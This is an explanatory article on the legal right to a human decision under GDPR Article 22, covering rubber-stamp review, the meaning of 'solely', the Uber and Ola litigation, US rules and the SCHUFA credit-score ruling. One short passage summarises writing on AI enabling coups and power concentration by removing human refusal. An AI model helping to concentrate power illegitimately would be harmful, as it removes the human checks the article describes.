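# Rubber-stamp review and the right to a human decision

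## What a right to a human decision promises

A right to a human decision legally entitles someone not to be subject to a consequential decision made by a machine alone, or to have a person make or reconsider the decision. The best-known example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, which has applied since 2018. It covers both companies and public bodies, so it applies to decisions about loans, job applications and welfare benefits. Such a right can remain in force but lose its effect, most simply when a person signs off on whatever the software produces.

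Suppose a woman applies for a loan on her bank's website and within a minute reads that the bank cannot make her an offer. Software has compared her details with a credit record and a cut-off, and no employee has seen the application. The record still lists a debt she paid off two years ago. If the bank may leave the decision to the software, she can apply elsewhere, but the same record will probably lead to the same answer. If a person has to decide, a loan officer reads the file, may ask about the debt, can look at the receipt she sends, and can lend to her despite the score. The right entitles her to have someone who could approve the loan think about her application, but that officer may still refuse, and need not be wise or generous.

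### The text of Article 22

Article 22(1) protects a person against decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal effects on her or affect her in a similarly significant way. It expressly covers profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as her health, reliability or performance at work. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, the Court of Justice of the European Union identified three conditions that must all hold: there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and its effects are legal or similarly significant. The loan refusal is a clear example, since Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as one of its two examples, alongside online recruitment without any human intervention.

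The Court held that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle, so the applicant does not have to claim anything, despite the word "right". A controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data and answers for it, here the bank) can therefore break the rule even if nobody complains. Scholars had disagreed about this. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, describes the minority view that people had to invoke the right themselves, and objects that this would burden those least able to do so. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, had noted that controllers might be tempted to break the rule and hope that people would not invoke the right.

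Article 22(2) lifts the prohibition when the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or when the person has given explicit consent. A bank that lends online will probably rely on the contract or on consent, so the prohibition is narrower than it sounds, and much of the applicant's protection comes from the conditions attached to the exceptions.

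Those conditions are in Article 22(3). A bank that relies on contract or consent must give the applicant at least human intervention, a chance to express her point of view, and a way to contest the decision. "Human intervention" here means that a person reconsiders the case after the machine has decided it. Where a statute authorises the automated decision, the statute must contain the safeguards, and the Court held that they must include at least the same three. Article 22(4) also restricts automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as health, ethnic origin or trade union membership. A controller may make them only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest grounded in law, and must provide safeguards in either case.

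A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who does not know the reasons for it. Articles 13, 14 and 15 therefore require the controller to tell people when it makes automated decisions of this kind and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Recital 71 also mentions an explanation of the particular decision. The legislators left this out of Article 22, and academics argued for years over whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation.

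The Court of Justice of the European Union answered this question in a case about an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, but it may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A firm that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a court or supervisory authority, which then weighs the interests of both sides. From such an explanation, the loan applicant might learn that the bank would have made her an offer without the recorded debt, and she could then find the mistake.

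The idea is four decades older than the GDPR. France's data protection law of 1978, whose final text is the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), barred public bodies and private firms from judging someone's conduct solely on the basis of an automated profile, and barred courts from basing such a judgement on a profile at all. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended a milder version, with exceptions, to every member state, and Article 22 of the GDPR later replaced it. Djeffal recounts that the European Parliament wanted the GDPR to rule out profiling that had serious effects and rested "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, but the final text has only "solely". Article 22 remains in force in the EU, but the UK has replaced it in its own version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D (Eduverse, *Automated individual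 decision-making*).

### A human before the decision and a human after it

Whether Article 22 applies depends partly on when a human gets involved. If a loan officer considers the application before the bank answers, and has the authority, competence and information to change the outcome, there is meaningful human involvement, so the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. If the bank instead automates the decision under one of the exceptions, the applicant can demand that a human review it afterwards under Article 22(3).

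An officer who decides each case before the decision takes effect looks at every application, including those of people who would never complain. A review on request reaches only those who ask, and it may come too late, when the seller has already found another buyer for the flat. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), mentions people about to board a flight, for whom the decision may take effect before anyone competent can step in. The later reviewer does have the advantage of hearing from the applicant. She can point to the debt and produce the receipt, whereas an officer who had only the file might see nothing wrong with it.

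Suppose the bank hires a clerk to click "confirm" on each refusal. He does not open the file, and he has no power to approve a loan. If the law accepts his click as human involvement, the decision is no longer based solely on automated processing, so the prohibition does not apply and the bank does not need a contract, statute or consent to justify automating. The applicant also loses the rights to human intervention, to be heard and to contest the decision, because Article 22(3) applies only to automated decisions that an exception permits. The duty to explain the logic also disappears, or at least becomes open to dispute, because Articles 13 to 15 tie it to the decisions in Article 22. Mike reports that national courts disagree on whether the right of access to the logic extends beyond those decisions. The applicant keeps the ordinary rights of data protection law, such as the rights to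 a copy of her data and to the correction of errors. Otherwise, she is worse off than if the bank had employed no clerk, even though the software made the same decision.

A loan officer who really reviews the application also takes the case outside Article 22, but the applicant gets a person's judgement of her case before the decision goes out, in exchange for the rights she loses. If a clerk only rubber-stamps the decision, she loses those rights without getting that judgement.

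In *Minding the machine*, Bygrave (2000) argued that under the 1995 Directive a decision still counts as solely automated if a person formally makes it but nobody actively assesses the automated result behind it. The AEPD likewise requires human participation to be active and more than symbolic, and since the SCHUFA ruling a credit score can itself count as the decision when the lender draws strongly on it. A clerk's click should therefore not stop a decision from counting as solely automated. The applicant, however, sees only an email with the clerk's name at the bottom. To find out that he read nothing, she needs to know how the bank decides, and her strongest claim to that information depends on the decision having been solely automated.

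### Why a human at all

The reasons that lawmakers and scholars have given do not all call for the same kind of human. The plainest is the correction of errors. Software works from the data it has and from rules fixed in advance, and a person can notice what they leave out. Bygrave imagines an automated loan service that ignores some details of a customer's life and so offers a smaller loan, on worse terms, than the customer really qualifies for. The customer may be quite content, having no idea that the offer is wrong. A review on request does nothing for someone in that position; only a person who looks beforehand could help. (Whether people remove more errors than they add is disputed.)

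The European Commission gave a different reason when it proposed the forerunner of Article 15 in 1990. Bygrave quotes its concern that people lose the capacity to influence powerful institutions if those institutions decide solely on the basis of a "data shadow", the image of a person that the records contain. On this view, the applicant needs someone to argue with. She can tell a loan officer that she has started a better job, and ask what would change his mind. So the officer must be open to persuasion and have some discretion to act on it, even if he is no more accurate than the software.

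Bygrave also raises the concern that simply being judged by a machine may, in some circumstances, injure a person's dignity, whatever the result. This is hard to test and depends on how people feel about it. Bygrave would give that feeling legal weight only to the extent that a considerable number of other people think it reasonable. Even so, it is difficult to see how the clerk protects anyone's dignity by clicking on a refusal he has not read.

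A right to a human decision is also meant to keep people responsible. In a parliamentary report that Djeffal cites, French legislators of the 1970s feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", though they granted that human decisions are fallible too. In 1992 the Commission warned that software gives its results an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and that a human decision-maker may attach too much weight to them. This is an odd reason for the rule that followed, because the Commission was describing an official who formally decides but defers to the software. A ban on decisions based *solely* on automated processing does not reach that official unless somebody checks how the decision was actually made. The drafters foresaw rubber-stamping, but their wording, read literally, rewards it by exempting decisions that an official merely signs.

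Recent writing on AI and political power supplies a reason for human decisions that has little to do with the individual applicant: governments act through people, and people can refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) applies this to police, intelligence services and armies. Their members can decline certain orders, and a government that harms the population they come from risks losing their support. Automation weakens both restraints. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) makes a similar point about coups, which have needed many conspirators but might need only a small group with highly advanced AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the extreme case of a dictator whose police and army are drones and robots that follow every order.

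These arguments are about what could happen, and they concern soldiers more than loan officers, while the GDPR does not govern armies. A weaker version seems to apply to ordinary administration. If a person must decide each case, a minister who wants to strip a disfavoured group of its benefits needs hundreds of case officers to go along, rather than someone to change a setting in software. Some of those officers may delay, object or talk to a journalist.

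One could try to build the refusal into the machine instead. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, has tried this in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which directs the model to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even at Anthropic's own request, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review* that quotes the passage, objects that we reserve this framework for those with genuine moral commitments. Human officials also each have their own conscience, whereas copies of one model will tend to give the same answer, and the company that trains the model can change that answer.

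### Rubber-stamping, repeal and breach

Rubber-stamping means approving a system's output without considering whether it is right in the case at hand. A nominal reviewer is a person who formally makes or approves the decision but has no real influence on it. The bank's clerk fits both descriptions, but a reviewer can fit only one. A clerk who reads every page but is not allowed to change anything is still a nominal reviewer, and a senior officer with full authority can still rubber-stamp. A reviewer can also agree with the system often without rubber-stamping. If an officer studies a hundred files and approves all hundred recommendations because they were right, none of those approvals was a rubber stamp, but an outsider could not tell that from the approvals alone.

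A legislature that wants fewer human decisions can repeal the right openly. It has to vote, opponents can object, and people know afterwards that the right is gone. A bank can also break the law openly, by letting software refuse applicants when no exception applies and nobody reviews complaints. A regulator who investigates will then find no human in the process for the bank to point to. When a clerk rubber-stamps the software's refusals, the right stays in force and the file looks in order because it records a name, a time and a click. This can happen without anyone planning it. The bank may have hired the clerk in good faith, and he may have read the files carefully in his first month.

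Rubber-stamp review can happen after the decision as well as before it. The applicant asks for human intervention, and a reviewer looks at the same score on the same screen and confirms it. She keeps her claim to an explanation and her right to contest the decision, and she can take both to a supervisory authority or a court. But she hasn't received the human reconsideration that Article 22(3) entitled her to.

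## When a decision counts as "based solely on" automated processing

Whether the bank clerk's click keeps a decision outside Article 22 depends on how one reads "solely". On the narrow reading, any human step before the decision takes effect is enough. On the involvement reading, the step counts only if it is meaningful human involvement. On the influence reading, the test is how far the system's output determined the result, and most of what the person did is irrelevant.

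### One hiring process under three readings

*Meaningful human involvement*, a report on recruitment from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes a hiring process that counts as solely automated on one reading but not on another. Software scores candidates' answers to a set of questions and marks each candidate red, amber or green. A manager can see the colours and read the answers, and she was trained to review everyone. In practice she concentrates on the green candidates, reviews some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them.

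On the narrow reading, Article 22 protects none of these people, because a human clicked on every result. A red candidate whose answers nobody read is in the same legal position as a green candidate the manager spent twenty minutes on.

Under the involvement reading, each candidate's decision has to be assessed separately. The manager weighed up the green candidates herself, so those decisions fall outside Article 22. She rejected the red ones without asking whether the colour was right, and the ICO concludes that she rubber-stamped those rejections and that they were solely automated. For an amber candidate, whether Article 22 applies depends on whether she happened to open his file, and he has no way of knowing if she did.

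Suppose she did open it, thought his answers were rather good, and still turned him down because the green candidates already filled the interview slots. On the involvement reading, a human made the decision, because she considered his case and could have invited him. On the influence reading, the software's colour rating determined the outcome, because he would have had an interview if it had marked him green. The Court of Justice adopted a version of the influence reading in SCHUFA, for credit scores on which a lender draws strongly. That reading has some appeal here too, because the software had sorted everybody before the manager opened her dashboard. Mike cites work by Binns and Veale on the difficulty of identifying which stage contains the decision when profiling runs through several stages.

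### The regulators' guidelines

The GDPR does not define "solely". The standard interpretation comes from guidelines WP251, which the EU's data protection authorities, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, adopted in 2017 and revised in February 2018. The Working Party's successor, the European Data Protection Board, has endorsed the guidelines. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but judges and regulators rely on them.

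The passage on "solely", which the AEPD quotes, first defines the phrase as meaning no human involvement in the decision process. That definition would support the narrow reading, but the rest of the passage largely overrides it. A controller "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight has to be more than a "token gesture", and it should come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, who considers all the relevant data. The controller should also record in its data protection impact assessment (the written risk analysis that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing) how much humans take part and at what stage.

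An employer can write authority and competence into a job description, but the reviewer has to consider the relevant data in every case. A loan officer with full authority who looks only at the score has not done this. The guidelines give an example of a process that falls outside Article 22, in which the system produces what is in effect a recommendation and a human reviews it and takes account of other factors before deciding. They give much less help with a reviewer who does all this and still follows the system nearly every time.

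National authorities have applied the standard to real organisations, and Mike collects several of their decisions. In 2021 the Portuguese authority examined a university's plan to use software that would watch students through their webcams during exams and calculate how likely each was to be cheating. The university argued that its professors would make the final decision on whether to investigate. The authority was not persuaded, because the professors had no guidance on what the scores meant and no criteria for departing from them, so they might come to validate the system's results routinely. This was a prediction, since the university had only proposed the software, but it shows that the formal power to decide is not enough when the person holding it has no basis for questioning a score.

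The Spanish authority reached the opposite result in the same year for CaixaBank, whose employees used customer profiles but exercised their own judgement on individual credit and pricing decisions. It held that Article 22 did not apply, but still fined the bank €6 million because it had told customers too little about the profiles and relied on invalid consent. In Italy, the delivery company Foodinho pointed out that its employees had set the parameters of its system by hand. The Italian authority rejected this argument too, because the system applied those parameters to couriers without a human reviewing the individual case.

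Some scholars would require more than WP251 does. Sarra argues, and Mike agrees, that human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the person intervenes specifically and materially in the individual case, in a way that would have altered the outcome. Read literally, this test means that a loan officer who studies a file and finds that the software was right has not intervened, so her review counts no more than approving the result without reading the file. It seems better to require that she could have altered the outcome and was looking for reasons to do so.

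### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

The litigation that most closely tested a company's actual review process involved ride-hailing. London drivers, with help from the App Drivers & Couriers Union, sued Uber and its competitor Ola in Amsterdam to find out how the companies' algorithms worked. They relied on the right of access in Article 15. That right is strongest for decisions covered by Article 22, so the drivers had to argue that software alone had made decisions about them and that these decisions had legal or similarly significant effects.

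Four of the drivers had lost their Uber accounts. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a case summary, a risk team at Uber used software to detect potentially fraudulent behaviour, and could deactivate a driver only after two of its employees agreed. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, a law firm's commentary, reports Uber's explanation that when the software raised a signal, the team investigated the facts, using internal protocols and its own experience, to confirm fraud or rule it out. On 11 March 2021 the district court accepted this explanation and found meaningful human intervention. The court required meaningful involvement, whereas the narrow reading would have required only the presence of the two employees.

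The district court's other findings depended mostly on how much the decisions affected drivers. According to Mike, the court regarded temporary suspensions after a fraud signal as reversible and thought the allocation of rides had only short-term economic effects. Ola lost on one point. Its system automatically penalized drivers for rides it classified as invalid, and the court found the effect significant because the penalty affected drivers' rights under their agreement with Ola. The court then ordered Ola, in a passage quoted by the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2021), to tell the drivers the main assessment criteria and their role in the decision, so that the drivers could check whether the decision was correct and lawful.

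A month later, a default judgment in a different Amsterdam case seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that on 14 April the court held that Uber's dismissals could be regarded as solely automated and gave the company a week to restore the drivers' accounts. Because Uber had not appeared, nobody had described the risk team's work to the judges, so we can learn little from the ruling about what a human review has to contain.

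The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did examine that work, and on 4 April 2023 it decided for the drivers. Uber again argued that members of its risk team in Kraków had manually investigated every signal of possible fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, this argument failed because Uber had not shown that the team's action was much more than a symbolic act. Nobody had been in personal contact with the drivers or heard their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, then used the conversation to decide whether to close the account permanently. Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, describes this as a rejection of Uber's "human in the loop" defence in *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

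Uber's description of its process seems to have changed little between the two courts, but the judges required different evidence. In 2021 they relied on the company's explanation, including its rule that two employees must agree. Two people can follow that rule by confirming a signal that neither has investigated. In 2023 the judges looked for evidence that the review had happened in particular cases and had sometimes made a difference. Records of conversations with drivers would have helped Uber, as presumably would a count of the drivers the team had cleared.

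The missing conversations affect both the quality of the review and the proof of it. When the accusation is fraud, the driver's own explanation of a strange route is probably among the most relevant data, and under WP251 the reviewer should consider all the relevant data. A reviewer in Kraków who has only the data the software used will struggle to reach a different conclusion. Still, the judgment establishes only that Uber could not show enough of what the team did, not that the team never read a file.

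The drivers won access to information on appeal, but the ruling did not give them their accounts back. Uber had to disclose the personal data behind the deactivations. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the three appeal judgments of that day, Metikoš (2023) explains that the companies also had to disclose which factors their systems took into account and how much weight these carried overall, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision. The court rejected a blanket refusal based on trade secrecy because the companies could disclose part of the information without revealing their secrets.

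The same judgments made the word "solely" more important, because the court limited the right to this information to decisions that fall under Article 22. Metikoš finds the court's reasons weak. The court conceded that the Dutch text, read literally, could also cover partly automated decisions, but it preferred the English and French versions, which Metikoš thinks allow the broader reading just as easily. Austria's authority had granted such a request in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated. Metikoš is concerned about people like the amber candidate, about whom a human makes the final decision after an algorithm has done crucial work. These people now find it harder to get an explanation in the Netherlands.

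The appeal judgments also cast doubt on a distinction that Mike draws from the litigation. Mike separates a single missed opportunity, such as a ride that goes to another driver, from a judgement about the person that changes his standing, such as a fine or a fraud flag. On this view, only the second is significant enough for Article 22. This fits the 2021 rulings well. But in 2023 the drivers had also asked how passengers were matched to drivers and how fares were calculated, and the Court of Appeal granted most of their requests while insisting that the right applies only to Article 22 decisions. The court presumably thought that allocating work and pay, day after day, can affect a driver significantly.

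### Uber after the appeal

In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not handed over enough to comply with the appeal judgment. The drivers' union ADCU announced the result in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

A separate complaint led to a much larger sum. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme brought it in France in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers, and the Dutch data protection authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French authority, lists three resulting fines: €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers, €290 million in July 2024 for sending personal data outside the EU, and €824,990,000 in August 2026 over automated decisions. The last fine concerned temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent deactivations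 for low customer ratings.

The Dutch authority based its finding on a "complete absence of human intervention", in the CNIL's words. Uber disputes the facts. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated a permanent deactivation. It also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, dated October 2026, records that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, and that there is no final court decision.

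The fine, though large, settles little about rubber-stamping, because if no human took part, the decisions were solely automated even on the narrow reading. The judges will face the 2023 question of whether human review was real only if Uber persuades them that its staff did review some of these cases. The authority did go further than the district court did in 2021 on the effects of a decision. It treated even temporary deactivations as significant, because a driver with a blocked account cannot earn.

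A collective action now before the Dutch courts will test the significance of pay and ride allocation more directly. In *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the writ, the Dutch foundation Stichting WIE International argues that Uber's system sets drivers' fees and assigns their rides without human intervention and in breach of Article 22. The foundation claims to act for everyone who has driven for Uber since December 2020 in the Netherlands, the UK and five other countries. Economists hired by the foundation provisionally estimate that 48% of the drivers in their Dutch data came to earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. No court has tested these figures.

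### The UK's definition

The UK has adopted the involvement reading in statute. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added Article 22A to the UK GDPR, under which a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act also replaced the general prohibition on such decisions with a permission for most of them, so the definition now mainly determines who gets the safeguards. The ICO regards the wording as a clarification, since it had long refused in its guidance to count a token gesture or a rubber stamp as meaningful involvement.

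The definition rules out the narrow reading but leaves nearly everything else to whoever has to apply the word "meaningful". Under Article 22A, that person must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. This partly reflects the influence reading, but only as one consideration of unstated weight. The Act also allows the government to specify by regulation which cases do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

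In the meantime the ICO contrasts two situations. In one, a human can exercise real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. In the other, the human applies the system's result without meaningfully considering whether it was appropriate. The hiring manager fits both descriptions, because the first concerns what a person is able to do and the second concerns what she actually does. She could have rescued any red candidate, but she did not think about them. The ICO resolves this by looking at her conduct, which must be right, because otherwise an employer could satisfy the law by granting powers that nobody uses.

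The ICO also holds, as the Italian authority did with Foodinho, that designing and configuring a scoring model does not count as meaningful human involvement, because the people who do this work do it long before anyone applies for the job and cannot influence a specific outcome. An employer must therefore involve a human meaningfully in the decision about every candidate or apply the statutory safeguards. If its managers consider only the green candidates, the decisions about the red ones still lack human involvement.

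### Wordings in the United States

American legislators and agencies have drawn this line in quite different places. California's privacy regulations, which became final in September 2025, cover technology that uses personal information to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making. They define substantial replacement as using the output to make a decision without human involvement, although the phrase itself suggests the influence reading. Human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision on that basis. An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for instance by supplying a key factor in it, but the agency dropped this after businesses objected. Companies that use the technology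 for significant decisions, such as those on loans, housing and jobs, have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers hiring and promotion. It requires a bias audit and notice to candidates but does not give anyone a right to a human decision. Its scope still depends on a phrase similar to "based solely on", because it applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's rules narrow this to cases where an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment. The law does not cover a company that treats the score as one of several equally weighted criteria, and the company itself initially decides whether it does this.

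Few employers have concluded that the law applies to them. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, since some may not have used such tools and others may have judged that their managers kept enough discretion. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" rather than "non-compliance" because an outsider cannot tell these employers from those that ignored the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations in the same group.

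Colorado's 2024 statute came closest to the influence reading. It covered AI systems that make a consequential decision or are a "substantial factor" in making one, and it defined a substantial factor as something that assists in the decision and can alter its outcome. That definition would cover every candidate in the hiring example, including the green ones, however carefully the manager read their answers. The legislature postponed the Act from February to June 2026 amid pressure to rewrite it, so the 2024 text is better evidence of how broadly a legislature can write such a law than of what Colorado businesses now have to do.

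### The case for reading "solely" narrowly

Most regulators have rejected the narrow reading, but the arguments for it are stronger than its reputation suggests. It fits the ordinary meaning of "solely". A woman who lives solely on her pension has no other income, not even a small wage. By the same logic, a decision to which a human contributed anything is not based solely on automated processing. The drafting history also supports this reading, since the final text left out the European Parliament's "or predominantly". So does the recruitment example in Recital 71, which involves no human intervention at all, rather than poor intervention.

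Legal certainty is a more practical concern. An organisation that risks a fine of hundreds of millions of euros should be able to find out beforehand whether the rule applies to it. On the narrow reading, a lawyer can tell from a diagram of the process. On the involvement reading, it depends on how carefully a manager read each file, so the same process can produce some decisions that are based solely on automated processing and some that are not. Two Amsterdam courts heard much the same account of Uber's risk team and came to opposite conclusions about it.

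Treating every decision aid as a decision would also cause problems. Article 22 allows solely automated decisions only on the basis of a statute, a contract or explicit consent, so an organisation's legitimate interest in using a tool is not enough. If a score counts as a decision whenever staff rely on it, a housing office that uses one to sort urgent cases needs one of those three grounds, even though the score is meant to help its staff. Some organisations would give up useful tools, and others might keep the tools but remove the staff, because careful human review would no longer make any legal difference.

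The argument from ordinary meaning proves less than it seems to, however, because Article 22 is about what a decision is *based* on, and a signature need not be part of that basis. The woman with the pension still lives solely on it if she also has an empty second bank account. When a clerk confirms a refusal without opening the file, the refusal is based only on the software's output. The rejection of "predominantly" counts against the influence reading, under which a decision with a real but minor human contribution could still count as automated, but it does not support the view that an empty human step is a contribution.

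Under the narrow reading, a bank can be certain mainly that a click is enough human involvement. Another way to make the line clearer is to list what a reviewer must know, do and be able to change, as California does. The worry about decision aids is serious for the influence reading but much less so for the involvement reading, which lets an organisation use any aids it likes as long as somebody with the power to disagree considers each case. That is a good reason to prefer the involvement reading as an interpretation of "solely", but that reading leaves the amber candidate with no claim under Article 22. Although he missed the interview because of the colour, a manager had read his answers and could have invited him.

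## The SCHUFA ruling: when a score is itself the decision

In the hiring example, the same employer used the software and employed the manager, so a regulator could judge the two together. In consumer credit, the score often comes from an agency that has never dealt with the applicant, and a bank employee signs the refusal.

Suppose the woman whose record still lists a repaid debt writes to both firms. The agency replies that its software produced a number but that it refused her nothing. The bank replies that it did refuse her, but that a loan officer made the decision. If both answers are legally correct, Article 22 covers neither firm, because the agency processed her data automatically without making a decision and the bank made a decision that was not solely automated. She also gets no explanation, because the agency has to explain only automated decisions and the bank does not know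 how the agency arrived at the number. This can happen whenever one firm sells scores to another, even if neither is trying to avoid the law.

Credit agencies argued in their defence that they merely calculate scores, according to JD Supra's *German court asks CJEU to clarify*, a report on the 2021 referral that led to the SCHUFA ruling. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that defence on 7 December 2023, at least for scores on which lenders draw strongly.

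### How a score became a decision

SCHUFA is a private company that holds data on more than 68 million people in Germany, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. Its score is a forecast of how a person will behave, for instance in repaying a loan. SCHUFA assigns her to a group with comparable characteristics and assumes she will behave as the others did.

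The applicant, known as OQ, failed to get a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score, which *To Score Is to Decide* (Genicot, Verfassungsblog, 2023) gives as 85.96%, and outlined its methods. It withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret, and said that its contractual partners made the actual decisions. OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner in October 2018. He rejected the complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating such a score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

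The Court went through the three conditions in turn. It concluded that the concept of a "decision" was broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness as a probability. In paragraphs 44 to 46, it noted that the GDPR does not define the word, that Article 22 covers acts with significant effects as well as legal ones, and that under Recital 71 a decision "may include a measure".

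The Court dealt with the condition "based solely on automated processing" in one paragraph, number 47. It treated the condition as met because everybody agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling and the Wiesbaden court had described the calculation as automated in its question.

The Court of Justice judged the score's effect on the applicant by how the bank used it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient. The Court of Justice therefore concluded in paragraph 50 that where a score plays a determining role in the granting of credit, the agency that calculates it makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The "determining role" test thus concerns how strongly the recipient relies on the score in making its own decision.

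In paragraphs 61 to 63, the Court gives the practical reason. If the score were only a preparatory step and the bank's refusal the only decision, the agency could avoid the conditions and safeguards of Article 22 even though its automated score had largely determined the outcome. The applicant would also get no explanation of the score from either firm. The Court called this a risk of circumvention and did not require evidence that SCHUFA or the banks intended to circumvent the rules.

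Article 22 is a prohibition that applies whether or not a person invokes it (paragraph 52), so after the ruling the agency itself needs one of the exceptions. It usually has no contract with the person it scores and has not asked for her consent, so it must rely on a statute. German law had a provision on scoring, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it was sufficient, because it regulated the use of a score but not its calculation. The Court of Justice left that question to the German judges, while noting that without a valid statute SCHUFA would automatically be in breach. A planned German replacement had lapsed by the time Blasek (2025) prepared slides for a conference. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that OQ's own case ended in November 2025, when the Wiesbaden court held that SCHUFA had to explain her score individually.

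### The missing bank employee

Once the score counts as the decision, whether that decision is "solely automated" depends on the agency's software, and nobody at the agency looks at individual applicants. The Court of Justice therefore did not need to describe the bank employee's work. It did not say whether he opened the file, what he could see besides the score, or whether he had the authority to lend to someone with a low one. His work matters only as part of the evidence of how strongly the bank draws on the score.

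That evidence was also thin. The Court of Justice normally takes the facts from the court that refers the case. Here it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding and on the wording of its question, which already assumed that the lender "draws strongly" on the score. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* also notes that the wording of the question suggested the score had a determining role. The ruling therefore sets a test but gives very little guidance on how to apply it to a particular bank.

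The refusal rate alone doesn't show whether a bank reviews applications carefully. At one bank, loan officers might spend twenty minutes on every file and refuse nearly all applicants with low scores, because the officers find for themselves that these people have usually missed payments elsewhere. At a second bank, software might combine the agency's score with the applicant's income and account history, and a clerk might confirm the result without reading anything. Half the applicants with low scores would get loans there because their incomes are high. Judged by refusal rates, the agency's score would look decisive only at the first bank, even though that is the only bank where a person thought about the applications.

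The first bank seems not to draw strongly on the score, since its officers would have refused the same people without it. But to establish this, a court has to look at what the officers do, and the Court of Justice did not explain how. The SCHUFA ruling does not help the second bank's customers, who have to argue that the bank's own decision was solely automated because the clerk's click was not meaningful human involvement.

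The Court left open whether the bank's refusal also fell under Article 22. In paragraph 63 it considered what would follow "even assuming" that the refusal did, and said only that the bank would be unable to explain the score. One loan application can therefore involve two automated decisions by two controllers. It can also involve one automated decision, by the agency, followed by a refusal from a loan officer who really reviewed the case. The Court did not say what the officer must do for the review to count as real.

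### Explaining half a decision

The Court had put *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the case about the €10 phone contract, on hold until it decided SCHUFA. Its 2025 ruling in that case settled what explanation people can demand for an automated decision. The history of the case shows that a person may gain little from an explanation that nobody checks.

The customer, CK, had already won a ruling in 2019 from Austria's Federal Administrative Court, which found that Dun & Bradstreet had not told her enough about how it reached her score. The company had said little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The judgment became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had met its obligation, even though it had sent her nothing new. The information CK did have showed very good credit standing, which gave her nothing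 to contest, but the profile behind the refusal rated her unable to afford €10 a month.

An expert appointed by the Viennese court proposed that CK receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert also proposed giving her a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the agency was telling the truth.

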